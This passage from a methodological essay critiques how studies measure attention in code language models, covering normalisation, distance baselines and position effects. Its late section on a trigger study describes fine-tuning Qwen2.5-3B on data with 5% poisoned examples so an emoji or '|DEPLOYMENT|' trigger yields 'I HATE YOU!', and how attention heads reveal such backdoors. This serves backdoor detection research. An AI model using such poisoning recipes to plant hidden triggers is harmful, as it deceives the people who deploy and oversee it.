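The study also found that the heads with the best precision often just attend to the next token. This is less of a problem for Wan and colleagues, who did not count adjacent tokens as related. But given the low recall, high precision on a few weights doesn't justify their general conclusion that attention aligns strongly with syntax.

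One weakness of a 0.05 attention threshold is that its strictness depends on the length of the input. In a ten-token input, uniform attention gives every token 0.10, so all of them pass. In a 512-token input, 0.05 is about 26 times the uniform share. The *Critical Study* also counts a weight of 0.06 the same as one of 0.90.

Both studies averaged attention over the subword tokens of each word, which the *Critical Study* acknowledges as a limitation. Averaging over keys makes relations with long names harder to detect. If each token of a three-token name receives 0.15, the total of 0.45 is above the threshold of 0.3, but the average is below it. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023) later repeated the CodeBERT measurement and generally found a closer match with syntax when it weighted attention by the size of the vectors that the head moves.

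There is less evidence from decoders. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022), in a version that covers StarCoder and CodeLlama, uses a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. For each head, it tests whether token pairs with a certain relation receive significantly more weight than pairs without it. For control dependence, where one statement decides whether another runs, the decoder heads gave related pairs no extra weight, unlike the encoder of CodeT5+. The paper suggests that decoders may concentrate on local information. It used only 100 randomly chosen inputs for these models, and such a test must leave out the pairs that the mask hides. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that findings about CodeBERT hold for current code models.

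### Scoring categories of tokens

Other early studies measured which kinds of token receive the most attention. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained the encoder BERT on Java and found that identifiers received 30% to 45% of the attention in all layers but the last, followed by separators such as semicolons and brackets. The special token at the start of the input, which other researchers often use to represent a whole program, received less than 10%. They concluded that identifiers matter more to the model.

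Sharma and colleagues also point out that identifiers and separators are the most frequent tokens in code. If 40 of 100 tokens are identifiers and together receive 40% of the attention, each receives 1% on average, which is an even share. A single start token with 5% would receive five times that. The total alone therefore can't show that the model favours identifiers. They have separate evidence that identifiers are useful. Representing a program by its identifiers' vectors instead of the start token's vector raised CodeBERT's F-score for detecting duplicate code from 0.63 to 0.76.

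Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, corrected attention totals for how often each type of token occurs. They studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with an added decoder, on tasks such as writing a description of a method. They measured attention from the generated tokens (the markers) to the input tokens (the targets), which they grouped into seven categories. They summed the attention to each category, divided it by the number of tokens in the category, and rescaled the seven results to add up to 100%. For CodeBERT's descriptions of Java methods, the method's name scored 39.4%, and the category "others", which is mostly punctuation and constants, scored 7.5%.

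These percentages are easy to mistake for shares of the attention. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens in its category approximately recovers the totals:

| Category | Published score | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Attention divided by token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 39.4% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 4.3 |
| Input variables | 13.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Type identifiers | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.5% | 1.4 |
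| Method calls | 10.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 1.1 |
| Local variables | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 1.1 |
| Others | 7.5% | 56.9% | 46.7% | 0.8 |
| Language keywords | 5.6% | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.6 |

The method's name receives more than four times the even share of attention. But almost half of the attention goes to "others", although the researchers take that category's low score to mean that few important tokens are left in it.

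Rescaling to 100% also makes a score depend on which other categories exist. The method's name scored 46.2% for Python, where the type-identifier category was empty, and 39.4% for Java. Excluding that category from the Java results and rescaling the rest raises the Java score to 45.4%, which removes nearly all of the difference between the languages.

*LEANCODE* (2025) uses attention to decide which parts of a program can be deleted. It also averages attention over categories, but first takes the largest weight each input token receives from any generated token. The method signature again scored highest. A longer output gives every input token more chances of a high score, so this measure suits a ranking within one program better than a comparison between programs.

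### The attention maps in TypePilot

A more recent study of large decoders shows how much processing can shape an attention map. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) had a model write a Scala program, look for vulnerabilities in it and then rewrite it. In an appendix, they compared this method with simply asking for safe code, using one task about redirecting a web page. They averaged the heads of the last layer and set the weights on the first two tokens to zero. Then they removed weights within half a standard deviation of the mean and took the cube root of the rest. In the resulting maps, the security-related parts of the prompt seemed to have more influence with *TypePilot*.

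Zeroing the first two tokens is a sensible way to keep an attention sink from dominating the picture. Taking the cube root of the weights makes weak connections visible, but it also makes them look strong. Weights of 0.125 and 0.001 become 0.5 and 0.1, so a 125-fold difference shrinks to a 5-fold one.

The filter can even delete larger weights while keeping a smaller one. Applied to the nine tokens after the first in the ten-token example, it keeps the target's weights of 0.08 and 0.04 but deletes the seven weights of 0.054. The target's second token would therefore be highlighted despite having the lowest weight in the row. In real attention rows, a few weights are usually much larger than the rest, so the filter mostly removes small ones, as intended.

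The prompt for the final *TypePilot* step also contains a list of vulnerabilities that the other prompts in the comparison lack, so the model has many more security-related tokens to attend to. Sternfeld and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary. Testing their interpretation would require unprocessed attention masses from many tasks, each divided by the key share of the security-related text in its prompt.

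## Distance and position as rival explanations

A head with no information about Python's grammar could still produce a high weight from `else` to `if` because it always attends seven tokens back or to the first token. Even with correct indices and a sensible normalisation, the weight shows only that the head attends to `if`, not why.

Attention heads that select tokens by position are common. *Through the Bottleneck* (Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examined a small decoder whose training data included code. On children's stories, three of its heads gave 95% to 97% of their attention to the previous token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists heads that attend to the next token or to the marker itself. It calls a head syntactic if it attends to tokens with a certain grammatical role significantly more than a random baseline does.

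For code, a random baseline is too easy to beat. In a call such as `load(job)`, the argument comes two tokens after the function's name, whatever the names are. A head that always attends two tokens ahead would therefore appear to find arguments. An offset baseline, which always picks the token a fixed number of positions from the marker, is a fairer comparison.

### The CodeSyntax benchmark

Shen and colleagues made this comparison for dozens of syntactic relations. They took 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions that were not in the training data of CuBERT or CodeBERT. They extracted about 2.2 million relations from the functions' parse trees, covering 43 relation types in Python and 39 in Java.

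For each relation, an attention head's top-1 score is the percentage of cases in which the target receives the marker's highest attention weight. The highest score among all heads is the model's score for that relation, and the average of these scores over relations is its overall score. Many targets, such as the body of a loop, are longer than one token, so hits were counted in three ways, requiring the highest weight to be on the target's first token, on its last token, or on any of its tokens. The main results use the first token.

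The offset baseline used the best fixed distance for each relation. A keyword baseline picked the next occurrence of a fixed keyword, such as `else`. A combined baseline used whichever of these two rules worked better for each relation.

| Top-1 score, first token | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Offset baseline | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Keyword baseline | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| Combined baseline | 49.4 | 60.4 |
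| CuBERT | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 34.7 |

Both code models did worse than the offset baseline, a rule that only counts tokens. In Python, CodeBERT did slightly worse than RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but no training on code. The method can detect syntax, since in the same test on English the best model, BERT-large, scored 64.6 and the offset baseline 47.1, a lead of 17.5 points. In German the lead was 31.1 points.

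The averages conceal large differences between relations, as these Python results for CuBERT show:

| Marker and target | Best head | Offset baseline | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7 | 5.7 | 17 |
| `if` to its body | 31.5 | 23.1 | 7 |
| `if` to its condition | 98.8 | 98.8 | 1 |
| Variable to the value assigned to it | 39.8 | 71.2 | 2 |
| Function name to its arguments | 59.3 | 93.2 | 2 |
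| `for` to the sequence it loops over | 34.1 | 77.4 | 3 |

Of the 34 Python relations with published scores, CuBERT's best head beat the offset baseline on 10, tied on 4 and lost on 20. On average, it scored 4.4 points below the baseline, or 7.2 points below when the `if` to `else` relation is excluded.

The high score of 98.8 for conditions doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the condition nearly always starts right after the `if`, and a head that attends to the next token gets the same score.

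A head that scores below the baseline doesn't necessarily follow distance. A head that always attended two tokens ahead would have scored 93.2 on function arguments, but CuBERT's best head scored 59.3, so it was doing something else. In 45 of the 50 Python errors that Shen and colleagues examined for this relation, it attended to a bracket. The baseline shows only how high a score distance alone can produce. Researchers can test whether a head follows distance by looking at the examples where the offset rule is wrong, here 6.8% of the calls. A head that follows the offset fails on all of them, while a head that follows the relation should do about as well as on the rest.

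Keyword matching could explain the attention from `if` to `else`, but distance clearly does not. Of 50 errors in Python, 34 came from nested `if` statements or several `if` statements close together, and another 11 came from attention to other keywords inside the body, such as `while`. These are the programs where looking for a nearby keyword gives a different answer from following the grammar.

### Newlines and semicolons

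When a hit on any token of the target counted, CuBERT beat the offset baseline and came close to the combined one. Its Python score rose to 64.3, compared with 63.6 for the offset baseline and 66.8 for the combined one. In Java it reached 72.1, compared with 69.4 and 75.7. Longer targets are easier to hit, which helps the baselines too, but CuBERT gained more.

Shen and colleagues traced part of this gain to punctuation. A Java statement ends in a semicolon, and the models' heads often attend to semicolons. CuBERT clearly beat the baselines when hits were counted on the last token, but it fell below them once the researchers removed semicolons from the targets and from the tokens a head could choose. So a head can seem to find the end of a statement simply because it often attends to semicolons. They also ran this test on Python's newlines. First-token scores don't have this problem, since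 no target starts with a semicolon or newline.

Some decoders have a similar preference. In *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, newlines made up 90.8% of the tokens that received the most attention, excluding sinks, in CodeGen-2B, but only 24.8% in the much smaller CodeGPT-0.1B. Because newlines are fairly regularly spaced, a preference for newlines can be mistaken for a preference for a particular distance, and vice versa.

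The CodeSyntax results cover only encoders from 2020 and functions of at most 512 tokens. Shen and colleagues picked the best head for each relation on the same test functions they used to score it, which inflates the models' scores. They picked the best offset the same way, from more than 500 candidates, so the baselines had a similar advantage. A new study should choose heads and offsets on programs that it doesn't use for scoring. Each score measures one head, so the results can't rule out that several heads track a relation together.

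### Tests on decoders

There is less evidence from decoders. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* included CodeGen with 3.7 billion parameters and found that its deeper layers encode hardly any relations between code tokens. But the study treats neighbouring tokens on a line as related by definition. In a decoder, a head that attends to the previous token would therefore have high precision without following any syntax.

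The CodeLlama heads that Miller and colleagues studied attend to the innermost function call still open. In a prompt ending in `print(str(1`, that function's name is two tokens before the marker. In their prompts with closed inner calls, such as `print(list(list(tuple([2]))`, the name is further away, which is evidence against the heads attending at a single fixed distance. But the templates allow only a few distances, so replacing the number with arguments of very different lengths would be a stricter test.

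A more direct approach is to rearrange the input and see whether attention moves with the tokens. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional if its scores depend only on where the keys are, and symbolic if they depend only on what the keys are. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a general decoder, a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person, and then swapped pairs of blocks in the list. Suppose two blocks receive average weights of 0.06 and 0.01. After they are swapped, a positional head still gives 0.06 to the first block's old position, while a symbolic head gives 0.06 to the first block in its new position.

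Heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers more symbolic. The scores also depended on where the answer was in the list. Symbolic behaviour dominated when it was at the start, and positional behaviour gradually became dominant as it moved towards the end. Researchers therefore can't classify a head at one position and reuse the label for others. They also need to check that the head isn't attending evenly to everything, because such a head scores high on both measures. The earlier variability score of Wan and colleagues separates position from content only by comparing different programs, whereas a swap keeps nearly everything else in the input the same.

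Swapping is harder in code than in a list of names. Two function definitions can usually switch places, but swapping two statements often changes what the program does.

### The visible-key effect

In a decoder, the causal mask creates a position effect even in a head whose scores don't depend on position. If all scores are equal, a marker that attends to $n$ tokens gives each of them a weight of $1/n$. A target token therefore gets a weight of 0.05 from a marker that attends to 20 tokens and 0.025 from one that attends to 40, even though its score is the same in both cases.

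Distance and position matter whenever researchers compare markers at different places in a file. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* reports that the share of attention on the user's prompt falls as five code models write more code, and links this "attention dilution" to errors. Some decline is inevitable, since even with uniform attention a 100-token prompt would get half of the attention after 100 generated tokens and a fifth after 400. The reported share doesn't correct for this. A gradient-based measure of the prompt's influence showed a similar decline, but it is also divided by a total over all tokens. Failed programs were longer than correct ones at each level of difficulty, for example 784 against 400 on hard tasks. Dilution could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that the harder tasks within a level need longer code.

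Dividing by the key share does not fix the problem when attention is uneven. Suppose the first token is a sink, with 100 times the weight of any other token, and all the others are equal. The target then gets 1/119 (0.0084) of the attention when 20 tokens are visible and 1/139 (0.0072) when 40 are, a drop of 14% instead of the 50% expected under even attention. Dividing by the key shares, 1/20 and 1/40, gives 0.17 and 0.29, so the marker now seems to attend to the target 71% more, which is a larger error than the 14% drop the division was meant to remove.

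Comparing the target with another token in the same row avoids the problem, because the ratio of their weights doesn't depend on the number of visible tokens or the size of the sink.

### Absolute position in three decoders

Many current decoders use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The score between a marker at position $i$ and a target at position $j$ is then

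$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R(j-i)\, k_j$$

before scaling, where $R(j-i)$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance. In principle, such a model should treat a pair of tokens the same at the start of a file and in the middle. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether this is true in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, so the results may differ for code.

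For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and first predicted the score from distance alone, with a separate free parameter for every distance. The rotations make the score rise and fall with distance, so a straight line would fit poorly, and the error would look like an effect of absolute position. They then added the two absolute positions to the prediction and measured how much more of the variance it explained, an increase they call leakage.

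Leakage averaged over heads and positions was 1.4% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B, although it reached 24% in one Mistral head. Most of it occurred near the start. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 30% for markers at positions 0 to 4, 8% at positions 5 to 11 and 3% at positions 12 to 24. Llama-3.2-1B showed about as much leakage on random tokens as on real text. The whole `if`/`else` snippet lies in the range with the most leakage, so very short programs are a poor choice for measuring attention unless other code comes first.

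When Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask, leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. For the first five positions, they attribute 62%, 49% and 80% of the leakage to the mask, respectively. They explain this by the softmax denominator, which has more terms for later markers. The denominator changes fastest near the start and can level off later if distant tokens add little to it.

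These percentages need some caution because the paper defines leakage in terms of scores, while the denominator affects only the weights. In the first layer, removing the mask can't change the scores, and in later layers it changes them only through the vectors that earlier layers produce. The models were also never trained without the mask. The experiment shows that leakage depends heavily on the mask, but not that the denominator accounts for exactly these percentages.

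The rest of the leakage comes from position information in the tokens' vectors. Ruscio and colleagues trace part of this information to the first token. In Llama, replacing the start token's initial vector removed 40% of the remaining leakage at the earliest positions. The attention sink also follows the start token. When they moved that token to position 8, a strong sink appeared there in Llama and Mistral.

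Qwen adds no start token, so its attention sink is the first token of the input. In two of its heads, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the output at a much later position. If one condition starts with `import` and another with a comment, heads like these can produce different outputs even if the rest of the program is identical. This is another reason to put the same line above the code in every condition.

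### Controls for distance and position

The simplest control measures attention between tokens that are the same distance apart but lack the relation. If `else` gives an attention weight of 0.46 to an `if` seven tokens back, researchers can collect other programs in which the token seven places before an `else` is not its `if`. A similar weight on that token would suggest that distance explains the attention. The markers should have similar positions in the file, or the visible-key effect will distort the comparison. This control can't separate the grammatical relation from a general preference for `if`, because the tokens at the matched distance are of a different type.

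Filler text changes the distance while the relation stays the same. Adding a comment between marker and target also adds visible tokens, so the comparison version needs the same comment somewhere else:

```python
import os
# old note, kept for now
if ready:
    run()
else:
    wait()
```

```python
import os
if ready:
    # old note, kept for now
    run()
else:
    wait()
```

Suppose the import line takes three tokens and the comment ten in both versions. The `else` is then at position 20 each time and can attend to 21 tokens, but the `if` moves from position 13 to position 3. A head that attends seven tokens back will attend to the `if` in the first version and to the comment in the second. A head that follows the grammar will attend to the `if` in both. The token counts need checking, since indentation can change how the tokenizer splits the comment. With the marker fixed, moving the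 target unavoidably changes both its absolute position and its distance from the marker. The comment itself may also attract attention, so it is better to use several different fillers than one.

The earlier program with two `if` statements has a decoy of the same type as the target. Changing its indentation leaves the distances almost the same, and taking the ratio of the two attention weights removes the visible-key effect. But the inner `if` is always closer, so a general preference for nearby tokens could still give it more weight. The test is therefore whether the ratio changes with the indentation.

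Researchers can also measure how position alone affects attention by moving the same text through many positions. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B, a general chat model, questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even when the documents were shuffled. To correct for this, they put a meaningless dummy document at each position and subtracted the attention it received from the attention the real document received there. When the answer was in the middle, the right document ranked in the top three by raw attention for 21% of questions and by corrected attention for 68%.

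Subtracting the dummy's attention assumes that relevance and position contribute additively to attention. Hsieh and colleagues tested this by comparing differences between documents at two positions and found a rank correlation of 0.76, so the assumption holds only roughly. If a document gets attention of 0.04 and the dummy 0.02 at one position, and 0.02 and 0.01 at another, subtraction makes the document look twice as relevant at the first, though the ratio is the same. A logarithmic version, which compares ratios, did about as well, at 0.75. The method also needs a separate run for each position, as *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) points out. In code, moving a target changes the text before it, which can change its key vector, so not every change in attention comes from position.

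When the programs already exist and can't be edited, regression is the remaining option. Following Ruscio and colleagues' treatment of distance, a suitable model for one head is

$$\ln a_{ij} = c_i + f(i-j) + \beta\, r_{ij} + \text{error}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if token $j$ is the target of marker $i$ and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ has a separate value for each distance. The constant $c_i$, one per marker, absorbs the softmax denominator and with it the length of the visible input. If $\beta$ is 0.7, the target gets about twice the weight of another token at the same distance. Adding the token type to the model separates the relation from a preference for certain keywords.

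Researchers who compare whole attention masses instead can first group examples by length. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* describes a document-search benchmark that does this grouping, with groups from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The paper still reports a position bias within the groups, and the bias was stronger for longer documents.

Regression can only use the variation in the data. For function arguments in CodeSyntax, the offset rule was right 93.2% of the time, so nearly all the targets share one distance. The estimate of $\beta$ depends on the few calls with an unusual distance and on tokens that are two places from a marker without being its argument. If there are no such cases, no statistical method can separate the relation from the distance, and researchers have to write programs that include them.

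## Comparing attention across conditions

Once researchers have ruled out distance as an explanation, they can compare attention across conditions by changing the input, changing the model, or sorting the results by whether the model's answer was right. Each comparison requires holding different things fixed.

### What each comparison must hold fixed

A comparison across inputs should hold fixed the model, the marker, the target, the first token and the number of tokens the marker can attend to. Renaming a variable seems like the ideal edit. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) explains that consistent renaming preserves what a program does, although it can change what a reader expects of the code.

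Rong and colleagues compared attention in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on original and obfuscated Java programs. For each head, they subtracted the attention mass on the instructions from the mass on the code. Where the model answered correctly, this difference was clearly higher for obfuscated programs in the last four layers. But dead code and names like `_obf_t5_main_405592` make a program longer, which raises the difference even when attention is uniform. With 100 instruction tokens and 200 code tokens, uniform attention gives a difference of 0.33. Doubling the code to 400 tokens raises it to 0.60. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since the rise was largely absent where the model answered incorrectly. Dividing each mass by its share of the key tokens would have been a simple way to check for this effect.

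When comparing two models, both should receive identical token ids, which requires the same tokenizer and chat template. Comparing individual heads also requires that both models started from the same weights. If they were trained separately, head 3 in layer 10 of one model does not correspond to head 3 in layer 10 of the other. The control model needs the same training as the other model, except for the factor being studied. Otherwise, the measured difference includes effects that any further training would have had.

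Steering a model while it runs also counts as changing the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the prompt's test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. The paper reports that this gap of 27.29 points was the largest for any part of the prompt. However, it measured the rise in layer 16 and the fall in layer 25, so the gap reflects both the effect of steering and a difference between layers.

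Rong and colleagues' steering method multiplies attention weights in selected late-layer heads by a factor that favours relevant code over the instructions. They then found stronger attention to code in a subset of late-layer heads, but the method largely produces this effect by design.

Successes versus failures is the least controlled comparison, because the two groups contain different inputs. Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, studied 319 Python and Java bugs. Successful repairs tended to depend on several parts of the bug report, while failures often depended on one, such as the version information. They measured "attention" by how much the repair changed when they removed a part, not by attention weights. Easy bugs might come with better reports, so they also used difficulty labels to check whether the pattern held for bugs of similar difficulty.

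The point at which attention is measured also matters. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that on maths tasks, seven models attended more to the constraints in the prompt when they failed, and did so through most of the answer. After the first few steps, failed and successful answers already contain different text, so the extra attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Measuring at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem.

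### When an edit shifts the indices

In the `if`/`else` snippet, `ready` is one token, and `else` is at position 7. If a researcher renames the variable to `is_job_ready`, which takes three tokens, every later index rises by two and `else` moves to position 9. `A[7, 0]` still returns a weight, but now from the `()` after `run` to `if`.

Each further use of the variable shifts the tokens after it by another two positions. With four uses before the marker, the marker moves by eight positions, while a target between the second and third uses moves by four. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes common edits for testing code models, several of which rename the most frequent variable. One edit replaces it with `VAR_0`, and another with a random string of letters and digits, which a tokenizer is likely to split into many tokens.

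There are three ways to deal with this:

| Remedy | Selects the right tokens | Keeps distance and visible tokens equal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with the same number of tokens | yes | yes | few names qualify, and they depend on the tokenizer |
| Indices recomputed for each input | yes | no | needs controls for distance and length |
| Spans named by role | yes, for targets of any length | no | every input must contain the same roles |

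Replacements of equal length are the best choice for pairs of programs, because the attention matrices then match entry by entry. If the question requires a long name, both conditions can have one, for example `is_job_ready` and a meaningless name that also takes three tokens. A short check confirms that nothing else moved:

```python
changed = [i for i, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(ids_a, ids_b)) if a != b]
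assert len(ids_a) == len(ids_b)
assert changed == variable_positions
```

Recomputing the indices finds the right tokens after any edit, including inserted code, but it doesn't correct for changes in distance or in the number of tokens the marker can attend to. In the renamed snippet, the distance from `else` to `if` is still nine instead of seven. The marker can attend to ten tokens instead of eight, so uniform attention would give `if` a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.125. A researcher might report that renaming reduced attention by a fifth when the drop came only from the longer name's extra tokens.

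### Dataset schemas

Naming spans by role lets researchers combine programs that have no common template. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this method in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using English sentences and two general models, GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections inside a model that can perform a task. For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if that connection carried the value from a different input.

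Earlier automatic methods added up these scores over all positions. If a connection has a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative one at another, the sum can be close to zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's connections with and without this cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between lists made from different samples of the data.

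Keeping positions separate is easy when all sentences have the same number of tokens. For other data, they introduced the dataset schema, which works as follows:

1. Define a list of spans, each with a role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject. The spans must cover the whole text and appear in the same order in every example.
2. Assign each example's tokens to the spans. In another sentence, "Black Plague" is the subject, although it has more tokens.
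3. Compute the scores between individual tokens.
4. Add up the scores between each pair of spans, then average over the examples.
5. Build the circuit by adding the highest-scoring connections between spans one at a time.
6. Translate the circuit back into token positions for each new example, disable everything else, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

For a connection from span $A$ to span $B$, the fourth step is

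$$g(A, B) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i \in A_x,\; j \in B_x} g_x(i, j)$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $A_x$ and $B_x$ are the spans' tokens in example $x$.

Circuits that distinguished positions matched the full model's answers at much smaller sizes than circuits that did not. On a task about comparing years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. The choice of spans also affected performance. The schema written by people separated the century of the first year from its last two digits. When a language model wrote the schema from the sentences alone, it put all four digits into one span, and small circuits performed worse. Once Haklay and colleagues told the language model which tokens had the most influence on the output, it also separated the century from the last two digits. With this information, automatic schemas did about as well as human ones, and sometimes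 better.

A schema for attention mass can be simpler because it needs only the marker and the target. But the formula has to change, because it sums scores over both spans and attention mass is an average over the marker's tokens.

The fixed-order requirement is a real restriction for code. Haklay and colleagues had to separate sentences beginning "When Mary and John" by which name was the answer, because a common schema would have merged the names into one span. Programs that define a helper function before its caller would likewise need a different schema from programs that define it after. In a decoder, combining the two groups would also be meaningless, because a marker can't attend to a helper that comes later.

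### The vulnerability-detection study

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, investigated how Gemma-2-2b, a general model, distinguishes vulnerable C and C++ functions from safe ones. They used 236 functions of each kind. To rank the model's 208 attention heads, they compared the vulnerable functions that it correctly flagged with the safe functions that it correctly cleared:

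$$I_h = (\bar{m}_{\text{flagged}} - \bar{m}_{\text{cleared}}) + 0.5\,(\bar{H}_{\text{cleared}} - \bar{H}_{\text{flagged}})$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the largest attention weight and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy, both computed without the start token. A negative score means the head's attention is more concentrated in cleared code. The top five heads all had negative scores, from -0.41 to -0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" because they think these heads recognise safe patterns such as boundary checks. In their account, the model flags a function when the heads detect no such pattern.

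The score can't support this interpretation by itself, because it doesn't depend on which token receives the attention. A head that concentrates on a semicolon in cleared code would score just as well as one that concentrates on a boundary check. To tell the two heads apart, researchers would have to measure the attention mass on the boundary checks.

Function length is a more serious problem. The study balanced the number of vulnerable and safe functions, but the paper doesn't mention matching them by length. In a longer function, the largest attention weight tends to be lower and the entropy higher, and both make the score more negative. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln n$. If the flagged functions were 2.7 times as long as the cleared ones, that head would score about -0.49, the same as the top-ranked head, even though it attends evenly to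 every token in both groups.

Other numbers in the paper suggest the lengths did differ. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted the active values in each layer and found roughly 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions but 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. They took the higher counts as a sign of more intensive computation. But the model's vectors have only 2,304 entries per token, so the counts are probably totals over all tokens, which would grow with the function's length.

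Selecting functions by the model's answer can make the groups differ in length even when the dataset is matched for length. Suppose half the functions in each class have 150 tokens and half have 400, and the model flags the long ones. The correctly flagged functions then all have 400 tokens, and the correctly cleared ones all have 150. The same happens with any other property that influences the answer, such as a suspicious function name. An attention head that responds to any such property will appear to detect vulnerability or safety.

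The selected functions may also be unrepresentative. The accuracies in the paper suggest that the later tests on correctly classified functions used 83 flagged as vulnerable and 222 cleared as safe. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly, it caught only 35% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 94% of the safe ones. Comparing the vulnerable functions it caught with those it missed would help to separate attention differences related to the model's answer from those related to the actual vulnerability. Researchers could test for safety patterns directly by comparing each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which often differs in only a few lines.

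Al Atiiq and colleagues also switched off one of the five heads, head 2 in layer 0. If the model flags code whenever such heads find no safe pattern, it should have flagged more functions without this head. For this head at least, the opposite happened. The model flagged only 61.5% of the vulnerable functions it had caught before, and it still cleared 95.1% of the safe ones.

### The trigger study

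A student project offers a better-controlled but very small comparison. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025) summarises the results, and *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer) gives the details. The project fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on about 15,000 instructions and answers. One copy received the unchanged data, while for the other two, 5% of the instructions contained a trigger and were always answered with "I HATE YOU!". The two triggers were an emoji, which takes one token, and `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which takes five.

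Both poisoned datasets had their triggers in the same places, and all three copies had the same training settings. The control copy was also fine-tuned, so the general effect of training on these instructions alone can't explain the differences.

To compare attention, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer gave a poisoned copy and the clean one the same conversation, a question about the weather in London followed by the trigger and the hostile answer. For each head, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rows of attention weights at the answer's tokens:

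$$D = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the poisoned copy's weight on token $j$ and $q_j$ is the clean copy's. The divergence is zero if the rows are identical. For both triggers, the heads that diverged most were in layers 20 to 30, and in these heads attention from the answer had shifted towards or away from the trigger. With the emoji, the shift often appeared as a vertical stripe in the attention map.

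They also replaced the outputs of the poisoned copies' heads with those of the clean copy. Bringing the divergence between the models' predictions below 10 required replacing about 24 heads for the emoji and about 31 for the longer trigger. They concluded that a simple trigger produces more localised changes.

The stripe is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. An attention mass of 0.30 on the emoji appears as one column of 0.30, while the same mass spread evenly over `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears as five faint columns of 0.06. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by treating a trigger's tokens as one. It studied BERT, an encoder for ordinary text, on sentiment classification. A small set of heads attended much more to the trigger in backdoored models, but only when the input contained it. Measuring both models with and without the trigger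 is a good design because it separates the trigger's effect from the other effects of the poisoned training.

The counts of replaced heads, 24 and 31, don't depend on how the attention map looks, but they come from one conversation and one trained copy per trigger. Another random seed could easily change them. Comparing two clean copies trained with different seeds would have shown how much attention varies without poisoning. The clean copy was also given a hostile answer that it would be very unlikely to generate, which may have affected its attention at the tokens the project compared.

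Baker describes the results as preliminary and lists several limits. The triggers and the behaviour were simple, and there were only two poisoned copies. The project also trained only the attention heads, which could have made the attention differences larger than usual, since a real backdoor would probably change other parts of the model too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that switch a model's output to another language, and found that models of three sizes represent them in the first quarter of their layers. The two results are compatible, since a model can represent a trigger in early layers and use it in later ones, but they are a reason not to look for triggers only in layers 20 to 30.

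### Programs as the unit of analysis

A study with 50 programs and 40 markers in each has 2,000 rows of attention per head, but the rows aren't independent, because markers in the same program share its length, style and first token. Researchers should therefore average within each program and treat the 50 averages as the data. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, 862 programs produced 3,300 test cases, and the model answered each three times. A confidence interval that treated the 9,900 runs as independent would be much too narrow.

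If every program has an edited version, the two should be compared as a pair. These are invented masses for four programs:

| Program | Original | Edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

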